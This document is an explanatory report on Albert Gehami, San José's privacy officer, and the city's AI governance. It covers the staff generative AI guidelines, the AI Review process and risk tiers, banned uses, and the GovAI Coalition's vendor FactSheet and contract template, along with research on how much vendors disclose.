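# Albert Gehami and AI governance in the City of San José

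## Who is Albert Gehami, and what does San José's privacy officer do about AI?

Albert Gehami became the Digital Privacy Officer of San José, California, in the fall of 2021 and took on oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in that role. San José is in Silicon Valley and has about 1 million residents and roughly 7,000 city employees. The privacy officer reviews new technology that city departments want to use, checking for risks to residents' privacy and risks from AI. Gehami also helped launch the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José started in November 2023 to share AI policies and purchasing tools.

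Gehami shares much of this work with the Digital Privacy Office, the privacy officer's team within the city's Information Technology Department, which has included the analysts Leila Doty and Angela Zhao. According to the speaker biographies for Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025* (2025), Doty led the writing of the city's AI policy and built its framework for buying AI. Gehami has often explained the city's rules in public.

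### From data scientist to privacy officer

Gehami has a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in public policy, both from Stanford. *Albert Gehami*, a biography on the engineering association IEEE's video site, IEEE.tv, lists two earlier jobs without dates. At Boston Consulting Group, Gehami advised public and private clients on data privacy, regulatory decisions and digital transformation. As San José's first data scientist, Gehami studied where to put resources for youth programs and how well emergency vehicles responded. According to the biography, the data science work shaped more than $20 million of yearly city spending, but it gives no breakdown. Minutes from the City of San José (2019) already list Gehami in the Information Technology Department in April 2019, so the consulting job may not have come first.

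Gehami became San José's privacy officer between August 10 and November 5, 2021. The City of San José's *Agenda* (2021) for an August 10 meeting of its privacy advisers still lists the post and its interview panel as an item of business. The City of San José's (2021) agenda for November 5 includes an introduction of the new officer, and the city's *San José Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting Minutes* (2021) give Gehami that title. *Flock Catchers*, a 2022 report in the local newspaper Metro Silicon Valley, dates Gehami's arrival to "last fall".

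Gehami's tenure is well documented from the fall of 2021 into 2025, but the available sources do not confirm whether Gehami still holds the post in December 2026. SPUR (2024), a Bay Area urban policy group, interviewed Gehami as City Privacy Officer in November 2024. Slides from April 16, 2025, for the City of San José's *AI Upskilling Program* (2025), a staff training course, give Gehami's title as Privacy Officer, as does the speaker list for the coalition's 2025 summit. The City of San José's *Digital Privacy* page now calls the post "AI and Privacy Officer" and names nobody. Forerunner's *Recap* (2026), which a software company published in June 2026, recounts a conversation with an "Albert Glee", whom it describes as San José's City Privacy & AI Officer and leader of the GovAI Coalition. It does not mention Gehami, and any link between the two names would be a guess.

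### Why AI went to the privacy office

In July 2023 Gehami told a reporter that privacy staff in many cities had been "almost 'voluntold'" (ordered to volunteer) to advise on AI. The remark appears in *San Jose, Calif., publishes generative AI guidelines*, an article from StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state and local government. Gehami thought the assignment made sense because privacy staff already asked how an organization uses data, how it processes them and what the processing produces, which are most of the questions one would ask about an AI system.

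San José's privacy work overlapped with AI before ChatGPT existed. At the November 2021 meeting, Gehami briefed the city's advisers on a transportation project that would turn video of intersections into anonymous counts of cars and near-collisions, and the group discussed the need to confirm that the cameras deleted the footage. The city's privacy principles also cover predictive and automated models. Departments may use these models to inform decisions, but a person must have some input and oversight before any decision. By early 2023, a city agenda included an "AI Review Framework". The city's *San José Digital Privacy and AI Manual*, dated July 3, 2023, combined privacy and AI in one foundational document. Later that month, the city added rules on generative AI to this existing process.

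Gehami gave a fuller argument in UrbanLogiq's *Ask the Experts*, an undated interview on the website of a company that sells data software to governments. Gehami said that careful collection of residents' data "all falls apart" if the data then feed an inaccurate or ineffective AI. Gehami also warned against assuming that the ordinary rules don't apply to AI, since the duty to keep data secure is the same whether someone reaches the data through a chatbot or a database. The argument has a gap, because a system can handle personal data impeccably and still give residents wrong answers. San José dealt with this by widening the privacy officer's job, and its AI principles now cover accuracy, equity and accountability as well as privacy.

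### Who decides what

A department that wants to adopt a new technology has to take it to the privacy officer. The City of San José's *Digital Privacy Precedent*, a running list of past reviews, describes three outcomes: rejection for conflict with the city's privacy policy, approval after a brief review, and approval after a longer one. The officer can therefore stop a department, at least on privacy grounds. AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the city's AI policy of June 28, 2024 in *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024). According to that summary, the policy prohibits real-time biometric identification (recognizing people by their faces or bodies as they pass), emotion analysis and social scoring. It also requires an AI review and allows discipline for breaches.

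Authority above the privacy officer is less clearly defined. The office is part of the Information Technology Department, whose director, Khaled Tawfik, is also the city's chief information officer and chairs the coalition's board, according to Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* (2026). The Office of the City Attorney belongs to the Digital Privacy Working Group, an internal body that dates from May 2018 and also includes the police, the libraries and the transportation department. The elected city council votes on funding and can initiate the use of a technology itself, as it did in 2021 with license plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and use software to read and log their plates. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit* reported that city officials approved an updated framework for managing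 AI and data across departments in 2026, so these responsibilities may have changed.

Outsiders advise the city through the Digital Privacy Advisory Task Force. The City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Task Force* page gives its mandate as to "advise and recommend", so it has no vote over a purchase or a policy. It has at most ten members and must meet at least twice a year; in 2025 the city scheduled four meetings. StateScoop reported in 2023 that the task force included professors from universities such as Stanford and Cornell, but the membership list that the City of San José attached to an October 2023 agenda includes no one from either university. It lists the chair of a local chapter of the American Civil Liberties Union, the chief privacy officers of Cisco, Washington State and Los Angeles County, a policy researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, and three of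 San José's own officials. Gehami is listed as staff to the task force, so the privacy officer carried its advice to the people with votes. In 2022 some members complained that their concerns about license plate readers had not reached those decision-makers.

The privacy office is small. The City of San José's *AI and Privacy Senior Analyst* (2026) is a job advertisement posted on January 1, 2026 for someone to lead privacy and AI reviews, respond to incidents, support the task force, run the GovAI Coalition's program and annual summit, and supervise one analyst. The city expected to fund the position only through June 30, 2026, with a possible extension.

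### The rules for staff who use generative AI

San José's best-known AI rules cover generative AI tools that employees can open in a browser, which produce text, images or sound on request. The city first issued these guidelines on July 20, 2023. According to StateScoop, the original version had five main rules: staff were to assume that outsiders could see whatever they typed in, fact-check the output against several sources, cite and record every use, keep a separate account for city work, and reread the guidelines each quarter. Gehami said that the task force had given input and that publishing the guidelines was a first step toward involving the public.

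The April 24, 2025 version of the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* has ten rules. Employees must confirm facts in trustworthy sources, such as official city documents or peer-reviewed journals, and may not cite the AI as the source of a fact. They also should not rely on a chatbot to find citations, since chatbots can invent them.

The rules for disclosing AI use depend on the medium. Images and video need a credit to the AI in every frame, even after heavy editing. Text needs one when the AI wrote all of it, as with machine translations and transcripts, or when it still sounds more like a chatbot than like the city. An employee who thoroughly rewrites an AI draft will usually not need to disclose that AI was used.

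Employees record their AI use in an online form that takes about a minute. They fill it in once for each new kind of use, so someone who drafts grant applications with AI reports that once, not for every application. The answers are anonymous. The city can learn from them which uses are spreading, but not whether anyone checked a particular memo.

The privacy rule is based on the California Public Records Act, which lets the public request government records. Prompts and outputs may count as these records, even on an employee's personal device, which is the main reason for the separate work account.

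Most of the changes between 2023 and 2025 loosened the rules or made them more practical:

- A first revision, in September 2023, added sections on copyright, on who owns the output and on the terms that users accept when they sign up for a tool.
- In January 2025 the city began to issue licenses for ChatGPT Teams, a paid version for organizations. The April 2025 guidelines accordingly exempt approved staff on city-issued tools from the ban on entering information unfit for public release.
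- Writing computer code with AI moved from the prohibited uses to the high-risk ones.
- A new section on the environment asks staff to use an ordinary search engine for general questions, to combine prompts and to request short answers.

The revision left some inconsistencies. The change log lists three risk levels, low, mid and high, but parts of the text still refer to an "intolerable" level. Public memos appear under mid-risk uses, with a note that the city treats them as high-risk. The closing summary prohibits staff from ever entering personal or confidential information into generative AI, without mentioning the exemption for city-issued tools. An employee who reads only the last page will therefore follow a stricter rule than the one at the front. Erring on the strict side is safer, but the mismatch is awkward in a document that staff are supposed to consult every quarter.

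One principle in the text is that "The person using AI is accountable for the content it generates." Gehami made a similar point in the UrbanLogiq interview, saying that nobody should expect the AI to be right, because "it is our responsibility to be right and serve our residents." This makes individual employees answerable for errors and leaves them to find the time to check the AI's output. When they use a tool that the city has no contract for, they are also personally responsible for complying with the vendor's terms.

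The city helps with that burden mainly through training. Gehami and Zhao spoke at the April 2025 session alongside Yingjie Liu of San José State University. The slides showed staff a tool from a colleague, the analyst Stephen Liang, that sorts through the "other issues" residents report to 311, the city's non-emergency line. The city says this saves more than 500 staff hours a year. That figure appeared on a slide meant to encourage people, but the scale is believable for a city that employs thousands.

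### Data first, then AI

Gehami's other settled view, that most of the work in AI is preparing the data, comes from working as a data scientist. Gehami told UrbanLogiq that "80 to 90%" of the time in that job went to cleaning data, which meant correcting spelling, fixing formats and checking that the numbers were reliable. With good data, "the AI part is pretty straightforward." Governments have talked for decades about data governance, the unglamorous work of deciding who keeps which records and in what form. Gehami concludes that if the "shiny toy of AI" finally gets people to do it, the city will benefit regardless of what happens with the AI.

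UrbanLogiq has a commercial interest in the view that data are the hard part, since it sells governments a platform for combining scattered data sets and closes the interview with a pitch for it. The percentage is also one person's recollection of one job. The view could still be right, and it fits the kind of analysis Gehami did for the city, where a misspelled street name could put an emergency call in the wrong place.

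It fits less well with the AI that cities now buy. A data scientist can clean the city's own records when building a model from them, but city employees can't inspect or correct the material used to train an outside company's chatbot, so the city has to rely on the seller's assurances.

This is why so much of the privacy officer's AI work happens in procurement, when the city buys goods and services from outside suppliers. San José assesses an AI system before buying or launching it, and again when the product changes, in a process called the AI Review. The review draws on two documents. The department that wants the system describes its purpose and likely effects in the Impact Assessment Form, and the vendor describes the product in the AI FactSheet, a GovAI Coalition form with 23 open questions. The coalition also offers a Vendor Agreement, a template of contract terms for AI purchases.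 For some systems, the city writes a Data Usage Protocol, which sets how it may collect, use, share and keep the data. The city lists the AI systems it uses in a public online AI inventory, earlier called the algorithm register. In October 2023, a month before the coalition began, the task force's agenda included drafts of a vendor agreement and of the citywide AI policy.

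## How does the privacy office review an AI system before the city uses it?

The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) describes the AI Review in seven steps, from a department's first request to yearly reports on a system in use. The handbook is dated March 18, 2024, and no newer edition for city staff appears to be public. Digital Government Hub's online library entry, *San Jose AI Governance Handbook* (2025), describes a later handbook as a model for public agencies in general, so the later handbook may not have replaced the city's own procedure.

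### The request and the risk level

A review usually begins when a department asks to buy technology that includes AI. It can also begin when a vendor changes what a product does or releases a new version. The department describes the project's purpose, the data involved and the benefit of automating the task. Under the City of San José's 2023 manual, the department submits the request as a ticket on the city's internal help desk. The same ticket covers the privacy review and the ordinary technology check, so a department buying something doesn't have to remember a separate form.

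Purchasing staff can use three questions to spot AI. Does the technology use data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions? Does it assist or replace human decision-making? Does the company advertise it with words such as "personalized" or "adaptive"? The third question is crude, but a buyer may have little information beyond the company's advertising at this stage. A single yes is enough to treat the product as possible AI, but no one approves or rejects the project yet.

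Some systems, such as video recommendations on the city's YouTube channel or accounting software that follows fixed rules, need no full review. The handbook requires a full review for predictive policing, facial recognition, license plate readers, translation on the 311 line and automated decisions that a person would traditionally review. It also requires one for any AI purchase large enough to need competitive bids. Under the 2023 manual, the office instead checked whether an algorithm was effective if it cost more than $250,000 a year.

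In the second step, the privacy officer carries out an "AI Risk Threshold Analysis" to place the system in a low, mid or high tier. The analysis has two factors: whether the people affected can opt out, and how severe the harm could be. Severity has five components:

- **Type of output.** A decision is riskier than a forecast.
- **Human oversight.** A system that runs unsupervised is riskier than one that needs a person to act each time.
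- **Area of life affected.** An effect on civil rights is more serious than an effect on recreation.
- **Duration.** Longer effects are worse, though the handbook leaves open whether a month is short-term or mid-term.
- **Reversibility.** Harm that nobody can undo is worse than harm that somebody can.

The handbook then describes what systems in each tier tend to look like.

| Tier | Can people avoid it? | Role of the AI | Typical effects | Examples |
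|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | They opt in | Informs people but automates no decisions | Reversible and usually short-term | Matching people to appointment times; autocorrect |
| Mid | They are in unless they opt out | Makes suggestions, and a person decides | Short- to medium-term effects on quality of life | Assessing loan applications for a loan officer; adaptive tutoring software |
| High | They cannot opt out | May drive decisions with little or no oversight | Major effects on rights, safety or quality of life | Recommending criminal sentences; real-time facial recognition |

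Low-risk projects can skip the full assessment. Mid- and high-risk systems both go through it, but high-risk reviews are more likely to involve public outreach and a city council vote.

The handbook gives one hard case, a chatbot built on ChatGPT that tells residents how to apply for welfare programs. It leaves open whether the chatbot is mid-risk or high-risk, because that depends on context. Residents can easily opt out if they can phone or visit an office instead, but opting out is nearly impossible if the city has closed those channels.

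The five components of severity also leave the chatbot's risk level unclear. The chatbot only provides information, but its answer can in effect be a decision, because a resident who reads "you do not qualify" may never apply. Oversight is probably weak, since a chatbot normally replies before any employee has read the answer, and staff can at best review conversations later. The area of life is income, food or housing, which is close to one of the handbook's markers of high risk, the automated distribution of social services benefits. How long the harm lasts depends on the mistake. A wrong office address wastes an afternoon, while a missed deadline could mean months without benefits. Whether anyone can reverse the harm depends on how the program treats late applications and whether the resident learns that the answer was wrong.

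Most of these answers depend more on the service around the chatbot than on the software, and the privacy officer has to get them from the department. The handbook's rule of thumb is to choose the higher tier when the risk level is unclear. Under that rule, the chatbot would start as high-risk, and the department would have to justify a lower tier.

The tiers also leave room for judgment in other cases. The handbook puts a system that recommends loan decisions in the middle tier and one that recommends sentences in the high tier, even though a loan officer or judge makes the final decision in each case. This is presumably because a person's liberty matters more than their access to credit. The handbook also lists software that compiles "a comprehensive profile of a client" as a low-risk example, which seems lenient if the client is a family in a city youth program.

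Known accuracy is one sign that a system is low-risk, but the vendor doesn't have to supply performance figures until the next step.

### Assessment, approval and monitoring

In the third step, assessment, the department fills in the Impact Assessment Form and the vendor completes the AI FactSheet, which covers topics such as training data, performance and bias. The department has to explain why it chose automation and what alternatives it considered. It also describes how the city can test the system before using it, how residents could appeal an error, how the service would continue if the AI failed, and who has the authority to switch the system off. Riskier projects may also need a Data Usage Protocol. The handbook doesn't give anyone a formal vote at this stage, but it requires both forms, so a missing one should delay the project.

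Public engagement, the fourth step, happens only when a system poses a significant risk or is of particular public interest. The privacy officer holds in-person sessions for residents who can't comment online because of language barriers or poor internet access, and incorporates their comments into the Data Usage Protocol. Residents can change the conditions of use this way, but they have no veto. The 2023 manual also required the office to post each draft protocol online for comment, but the 2024 handbook does not describe this step.

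The fifth step is the main point at which the city can stop a project. The privacy officer and the Cybersecurity Office approve the project, reject it or send it back for changes. Depending on the risk, it may also need the council's approval. Under the 2023 manual, a high-risk project without an existing protocol went automatically to the City Manager's Office. Under the 2024 handbook, the chief information officer decides whether a review goes to a council committee.

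The sixth step is preparing for launch. The office publishes the protocol and both forms and adds the system to the AI inventory. Staff also get training, often from the vendor. The handbook includes no further decision at this step.

Monitoring is the seventh step. The department that runs the system writes an Annual Usage Report, typically one or two pages long, with the measures that the protocol requires, such as accuracy or cost. The department therefore evaluates its own system. The duty to report comes from the protocol, so a system without a protocol has no annual report.

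The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires the city to stop using a system if staff or the privacy officer finds that it no longer has a positive outcome, unless the chief information officer grants an exception. Employees who learn that an AI has caused harm must report it within 24 hours to their supervisor, the privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations.

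When the city invites competitive bids through a request for proposals (RFP), it has not yet chosen a vendor to fill in the FactSheet, so every bidder answers the questions instead. The city offers its departments a sample set in ten categories, including training data, bias, reliability and independent studies. Each category includes one question that the bidder must answer in plain language. Evaluators can score each category up to five. For studies, a bidder with independent research and representative training data gets a five, and one with no studies gets a one.

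For translation tools, the handbook suggests asking about the delay between speech and translation and how well the tool performs in Spanish, Tagalog, Mandarin and Vietnamese. The scoring model is only a guide and sets no minimum, so a bidder with a poor answer on bias could still win on other grounds. A large purchase of this type began in October 2025, when the City of San José's *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025) announced a search for a tool for city staff.

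### What the city refuses

The 2024 policy bans some uses regardless of what a review might find. Its list, which is not exhaustive, includes biometric identification, emotion analysis (reading feelings from faces or body movements), social scoring (classifying people by behavior, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics) and cognitive behavioral manipulation. It also includes fully automated decisions, made without meaningful human oversight, that substantially affect people's rights or safety.

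The ban on "real-time and covert" biometric identification could cover only identification that is both real-time and covert, or it could cover either kind. The handbook, which is three months older, still lists real-time facial recognition as high-risk, which means a project using it could in principle be approved. Staff who consult only the handbook could miss the ban.

City officials approved an updated framework in April 2026 that may have changed the policy, but its effect on the AI Review is unclear because StateScoop's article, which cited a LinkedIn post by Tawfik, listed no specific changes. The council may not have voted on the framework. tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), which reproduces the agenda for April 7, shows an item on turning the GovAI Coalition into a nonprofit but none on a policy framework, and Government Technology also described the council's unanimous vote as one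 on the nonprofit. Tawfik and the city manager, Jennifer Maguire, approved the 2024 policy by signing it, so the update could have been approved the same way.

In March 2026, the city's largest public-sector union proposed a ban on using AI to replace workers, according to StateScoop. The 2024 policy does not include such a ban.

Past refusals help show what the privacy officer considers unacceptable. The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* lists several, without dates. One vendor proposed cameras that would identify and track people experiencing chronic homelessness. The city refused because the monitoring was highly invasive and the people it targeted posed no immediate threat to life, safety or property. Another vendor offered the city $10,000 for permission to give schoolchildren wearable bands that would track their health and location during the school day. The city also refused,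 citing the sensitivity of children's data and the unclear value to families.

The city did approve the traffic cameras that Gehami had described to its advisers in 2021, on condition that the cameras record no audio, that staff keep only short clips of incidents such as near-collisions, and that all other images be deleted.

### Whether AI needs its own privacy rules

Gehami told UrbanLogiq that the ordinary rules on data still apply when a system uses AI, and these decisions fit that view. The published reasons for refusing systems are weak security, sensitive data, invasive monitoring and possible misuse by others. None of the refusals is based on inaccuracy or bias, partly because the list is about privacy. Still, a reviewer could have rejected the homelessness cameras without any special rules for AI.

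The City of San José's 2023 manual shows the steps added to the existing privacy review for AI: a separate risk analysis, an impact assessment, the vendor's FactSheet and an entry in the public register. Most of them deal with accuracy, fairness and human oversight, so they extend the privacy rules without contradicting them.

Gehami is right that the old duties still apply to AI, but the city has found that it needs some new ones too, and some of its new questions are about privacy. Bidders have to explain whether prompts and outputs will be used to train future versions of the model, a use of residents' data that an ordinary database doesn't involve. San José's generative AI guidelines also warn staff that a chatbot's answer may contain another user's personal information.

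### AI that arrives without a purchase request

The review's main weakness is that it starts only when someone files a request or reports an update. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that cities often acquire AI in ways that skip some or all of the formal purchasing process. The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven U.S. cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the cities' policies and purchasing documents. They did not name the cities, which may or may not include San José.

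In some of these cities, employees could buy cheap software with a government purchasing card without telling anyone. Free and donated tools could also bypass the purchasing department. Cities sometimes adopted another government's contract, often without negotiating their own terms. One technology official recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information. A procurement director explained that spending limits use price to sort projects by risk. Price may be a workable measure of risk for school buses, but a free transcription tool can do more damage than expensive accounting software.

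The study is small and, by its own account, skewed toward large cities because it recruited through personal contacts. It shows that AI arrives by these routes but doesn't measure how much.

San José has closed some of these gaps on paper. Its AI policy covers every system the city deploys, whatever the price, and the 2023 manual lets departments request a privacy review for projects that involve no purchase. The help desk ticket resembles the process in one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, where requests went through a central system, so an analyst was "pretty confident" of catching any AI.

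San José also lets employees use chatbots it has no contract for, as long as they follow the generative AI guidelines. Fully reviewing thousands of employees' chatbot accounts would overwhelm a small office, so lighter rules make sense there. The drawback is that the usage form is anonymous, so the office can't trace a worrying entry to the person who made it.

Products the city already owns raise a similar problem. The same guidelines note that software makers often switch generative AI on by default, as with meeting tools that take notes at every meeting on an employee's calendar. The handbook allows for a new review when a product changes this way, but someone has to notice and report the change. The Finance Department must ask vendors to disclose AI when it seeks bids, but this does little to identify AI added to software the city bought years earlier.

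### The gaps the city found in its own process

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. In an undated self-assessment from before the 2024 policy, the City of San José graded its work on each of the framework's 72 items from 1 (no action) to 4 (established and constantly improving), with 3 meaning fully operational.

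The city averaged 2.8 on "Map", which concerns understanding risks in context, 2.3 on both "Govern" and "Manage", and 1.7 on "Measure", which concerns testing and tracking those risks. The city said the "Measure" score was low partly because some items were about developing AI models, and it buys most of its systems. It also told NIST that the exercise was tedious and that many of the items were redundant.

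The self-assessment identified four gaps. The city has closed the first, the lack of a citywide AI policy. It has made progress on the second, staff education, through courses such as its AI training in April 2025. The third was that people who used a system lacked formal ways to give feedback. Departments now have AI leads who can raise concerns with the privacy office, and staff have the 24-hour rule for reporting harm.

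The fourth gap, in evaluation, is still mostly open. The 2024 policy addressed part of it by adding rules for retiring a system. But neither the handbook nor the policy sets out a procedure for stress-testing a system or detecting "drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The city had planned to explore a partnership with an outside organization to improve evaluation, but no result appears to be public.

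## What does Gehami want from AI vendors, and does the GovAI Coalition obtain it?

Gehami has two main demands of companies that sell AI to San José. The city must own its data and be able to get it back in a usable form, and the company must protect that data to the city's standard. In the interview with UrbanLogiq, Gehami complained that cities too often give data to a company and then can't retrieve it, or find it in "a weird format" that nobody can download or reuse.

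Gehami reasons that a city can protect only the data it controls. A city that can't export its records will also struggle to change vendors. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, gives two examples of severe dependence on vendors. Arkansas could not explain the details of a model that determined people's Medicaid benefits, and an Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, calling it a vendor's trade secret.

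Gehami wants to know how a vendor handles data and whether its security practices match the city's. Vendors with sensitive data should follow recognized security standards. Gehami is more relaxed about data on traffic flow or water management, which raise few privacy concerns, and favors publishing them so that universities and others can use them.

### The case for acting together

In SPUR's *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024), Gehami argued that no single agency is large enough to influence the future of AI, but that agencies with common expectations have leverage over the industry. A vendor that refuses a demand made by hundreds of cities risks losing far more sales than if only one city had made it. Complying also takes less work per customer, because the vendor can give every city the same set of answers.

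Polsky and Doty (2024) make a similar argument in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*. Doty was working on AI for San José at the time. Their argument depends on two claims: companies can't sell a different product to each jurisdiction, and state and local agencies are a significant group of customers. The second claim applies more to a firm that sells permit software, which needs cities as customers, than to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, which has plenty of others.

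San Antonio's experience supports Gehami's view that one city is too small. Emily Royall led the team that tested new technology there, and *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes nearly 30 trials with vendors. Some image-sorting software that companies had trained on closed campuses in the Midwest failed on San Antonio's streets. When the team used its test results to set requirements for large purchases, it quickly found that it lacked the market leverage to succeed.

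It is harder to establish whether many cities together have enough leverage. That depends on how many will insist on the same terms and decline to buy from a vendor that refuses them.

### How the coalition began

According to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's main web page, San José proposed forming a coalition in 2023. Companies had been hesitant to answer city staff's questions about privacy and their use of data, and staff at other agencies had the same complaint. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023.

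In his account to SPUR, Gehami starts a little earlier and credits Leila Doty with saying the city needed to think about how to govern AI. The city then issued its generative AI guidelines, and officials around the country asked Gehami, Doty and Tawfik if they could use them. The early conversations included San Antonio, Austin, San Diego, Cleveland, Colorado's Department of Revenue and TriMet, the Portland area's transit agency. These agencies found they were looking at the same AI systems and had many of the same questions. The two accounts are compatible, since the guidelines brought the agencies into contact and their trouble with vendors gave them a reason to organize.

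The coalition published its first templates on March 13, 2024. They included the AI FactSheet, a model AI policy and a plan for responding to AI incidents. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) thanks working group leaders from nine agencies, along with a San José team of Tawfik, Gehami, Doty, Matthew Jacquez and Angela Zhao.

### The questions on the AI FactSheet

The coalition compares the FactSheet to the nutrition facts on a food package. The form builds on an earlier one from IBM Research. Vendors fill it in during procurement, which in San José means during the assessment step of the AI Review.

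In the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, the vendor first describes what the system does, where it is intended to work and which settings a buyer can change. The vendor then explains how it trained the system, whether it obtained all the training data legally, what kind of model the system uses and how often it updates that model. The vendor also states whether customers can stay on the current version when a new one comes out, which is useful to know because a city without that choice could test one version and end up running another.

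The vendor gives its performance measures, its current results and the data used in its tests. It also describes the conditions in which the system works poorly and the errors it can make. The question on bias begins "What biases does the tool exhibit", which makes it awkward for a vendor to reply that there are none. The remaining questions cover human override, independent studies, access for people with disabilities and ways for an agency to report problems.

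The form barely covers Gehami's two demands. One question covers security, and it only requires the vendor to list its certifications and the data protection frameworks it follows. No question covers who owns a city's data or how the city can export it, so a city has to settle those points in a contract.

### The Vendor Agreement and what makes it binding

The GovAI Coalition describes ten provisions in the Vendor Agreement, including ones on performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. Slides from the City of San José, which predate the launch, list eleven draft headings, including explainability, notice to the public, ongoing monitoring and training.

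The draft headings don't include data ownership. The coalition's guide treats privacy and cybersecurity as outside the agreement's scope and links to separate example addenda for them. Gehami told UrbanLogiq about working with the coalition on contract language that keeps cities in control of their data. The coalition has updated its templates since 2024, so a newer version may include that language. But a city that attached only the 2024 Vendor Agreement could miss the protection Gehami cares about most.

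Everett, Washington, has such clauses in its *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), a two-year, $460,000 contract with a software company. Nine of the agreement's AI requirements have nearly the same headings as those in San José's draft. Their wording probably comes from the coalition's template, although the requirements don't mention the coalition.

- On performance, the company must give the city the means to monitor the AI's accuracy, such as its rate of false positives (cases it flags wrongly). The clause sets no minimum accuracy.
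- On bias, the company must provide evidence that it manages bias effectively for the setting where the city will use the AI.
- On human oversight, a person must be able to override any output, and the person's decision takes precedence.
- On incidents, there is no separate heading, but the company must monitor the AI and promptly tell the city about any behavior that violates the requirements.
- On auditing, the city may inspect relevant documents, services and work processes. The company must cooperate at no extra cost and keep records for at least seven years after the final payment.

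These clauses bind Govstream because they are part of a contract. A FactSheet on its own is only a company's description of its product. On the GovAI Coalition's sign-up form, vendors pledge to complete a FactSheet and keep it up to date, but this is only a promise. The Vendor Agreement makes the FactSheet a contractual duty. As Polsky and Doty explain, the vendor has to maintain an accurate version, so a false answer could be a breach of contract.

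Polsky and Doty illustrate the need for this with a translation software vendor that refused to share its product's accuracy figure, calling it proprietary. The agency was trying to compare bids and could not make the vendor disclose the figure.

Contract terms have limits too. Agencies adapt the template to their own needs, so a vendor can bargain for weaker wording. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for governments buying AI, warns that even the strictest contract does not guarantee against risk and that unrealistic demands can make negotiations fail. An audit right also does little for a city with nobody to carry out the audit, a concern for an office as small as San José's.

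### What vendors disclose

The best evidence on the FactSheet is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 39 completed FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, and on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the FactSheet answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit.

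Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets earned the top score on intended use and its limits. Vendors disclosed much less about training data, and 22 FactSheets received the lowest score in that category. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Another ten FactSheets scored 2. In these, vendors typically named a type of data, such as public government web pages, but rarely said how they got the data or which people it represented.

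Vendors' disclosure of performance was about as bad. They reported no results on 21 of the 39 FactSheets, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Some of the others gave a number that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available data set, so a city could not rerun the test or easily compare two products. The form also invited vendors to share their strategy for responsible AI, but many left the space blank, supplied a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

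These scores are poor for a form meant to help cities evaluate AI. But they measure how much vendors disclosed, and a product with a thin FactSheet may still work well. The researchers also had to decide which answers to count toward each score, because the scale was not designed for this form. Their sample includes only vendors that chose to take part in the coalition, so companies that stay away may well disclose even less.

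Vendors had a reason to treat the form as marketing, because the coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry where customers may first learn about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Another, asked about performance, reported that its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70 to 90%, which is useful but doesn't show whether the reports are correct. Some buyers encouraged this approach. A finance specialist at one city agency didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

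Vendors also feared that anything they wrote to a government could become public under records laws and reach their competitors. Others couldn't answer even if they wanted to, because they had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and knew little about its training data. Several people suggested adding standard options for the most common models, which would at least save vendors from writing vague answers about them.

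The coalition does little to catch weak answers from vendors. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, its internal review focuses mainly on whether a FactSheet is complete, rather than on its technical quality or accuracy. Each agency has to judge the answers itself, and many lack the expertise to do so.

The researchers still think the FactSheet is worth keeping as a way to start a conversation. One vendor wrote that its system's results "totally depend on the use case", which is useless as a final answer but helps a city see what to ask next. A privacy specialist at a city agency recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a "gotcha". The answer was imperfect, but the agency and the vendor could work from it.

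This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that information is missing. The support comes mostly from interviews with people already involved in the coalition, and the study did not measure how often a vague answer led to a better one. A conversation also takes up time that the form was supposed to save.

### Proposals for getting better answers

Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base any certification of quality on FactSheets alone. They suggest combining them with independent audits, trial runs and direct testing, and helping governments share how past purchases turned out.

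Kim and Kesari propose stricter rules for the fact sheet. States would refuse to award or renew a contract unless the vendor had completed one, and vendors would update it whenever they retrained the model or the use of the system changed. Their version would include results of bias audits across protected groups and rules for keeping and deleting data. They also want standard contract clauses on AI and a review, modeled on San José's, that gives riskier systems more scrutiny.

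Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. About 77% were standard boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages don't show how many contracts lack such protections, since one strong clause can provide a lot of protection. In a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, the average term was seven years, so a state that leaves out a protection may wait that long for another chance to ask for it.

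Mandatory fact sheets would end blank forms but might not end vague ones, because a vendor worried about competitors would still have a reason to be vague. Kim and Kesari's demand for specific audit results is more promising than the mandate itself, since an evaluator can see at once whether the numbers are there. Kuehnert and colleagues leave to future research whether mandatory disclosure produces better answers.

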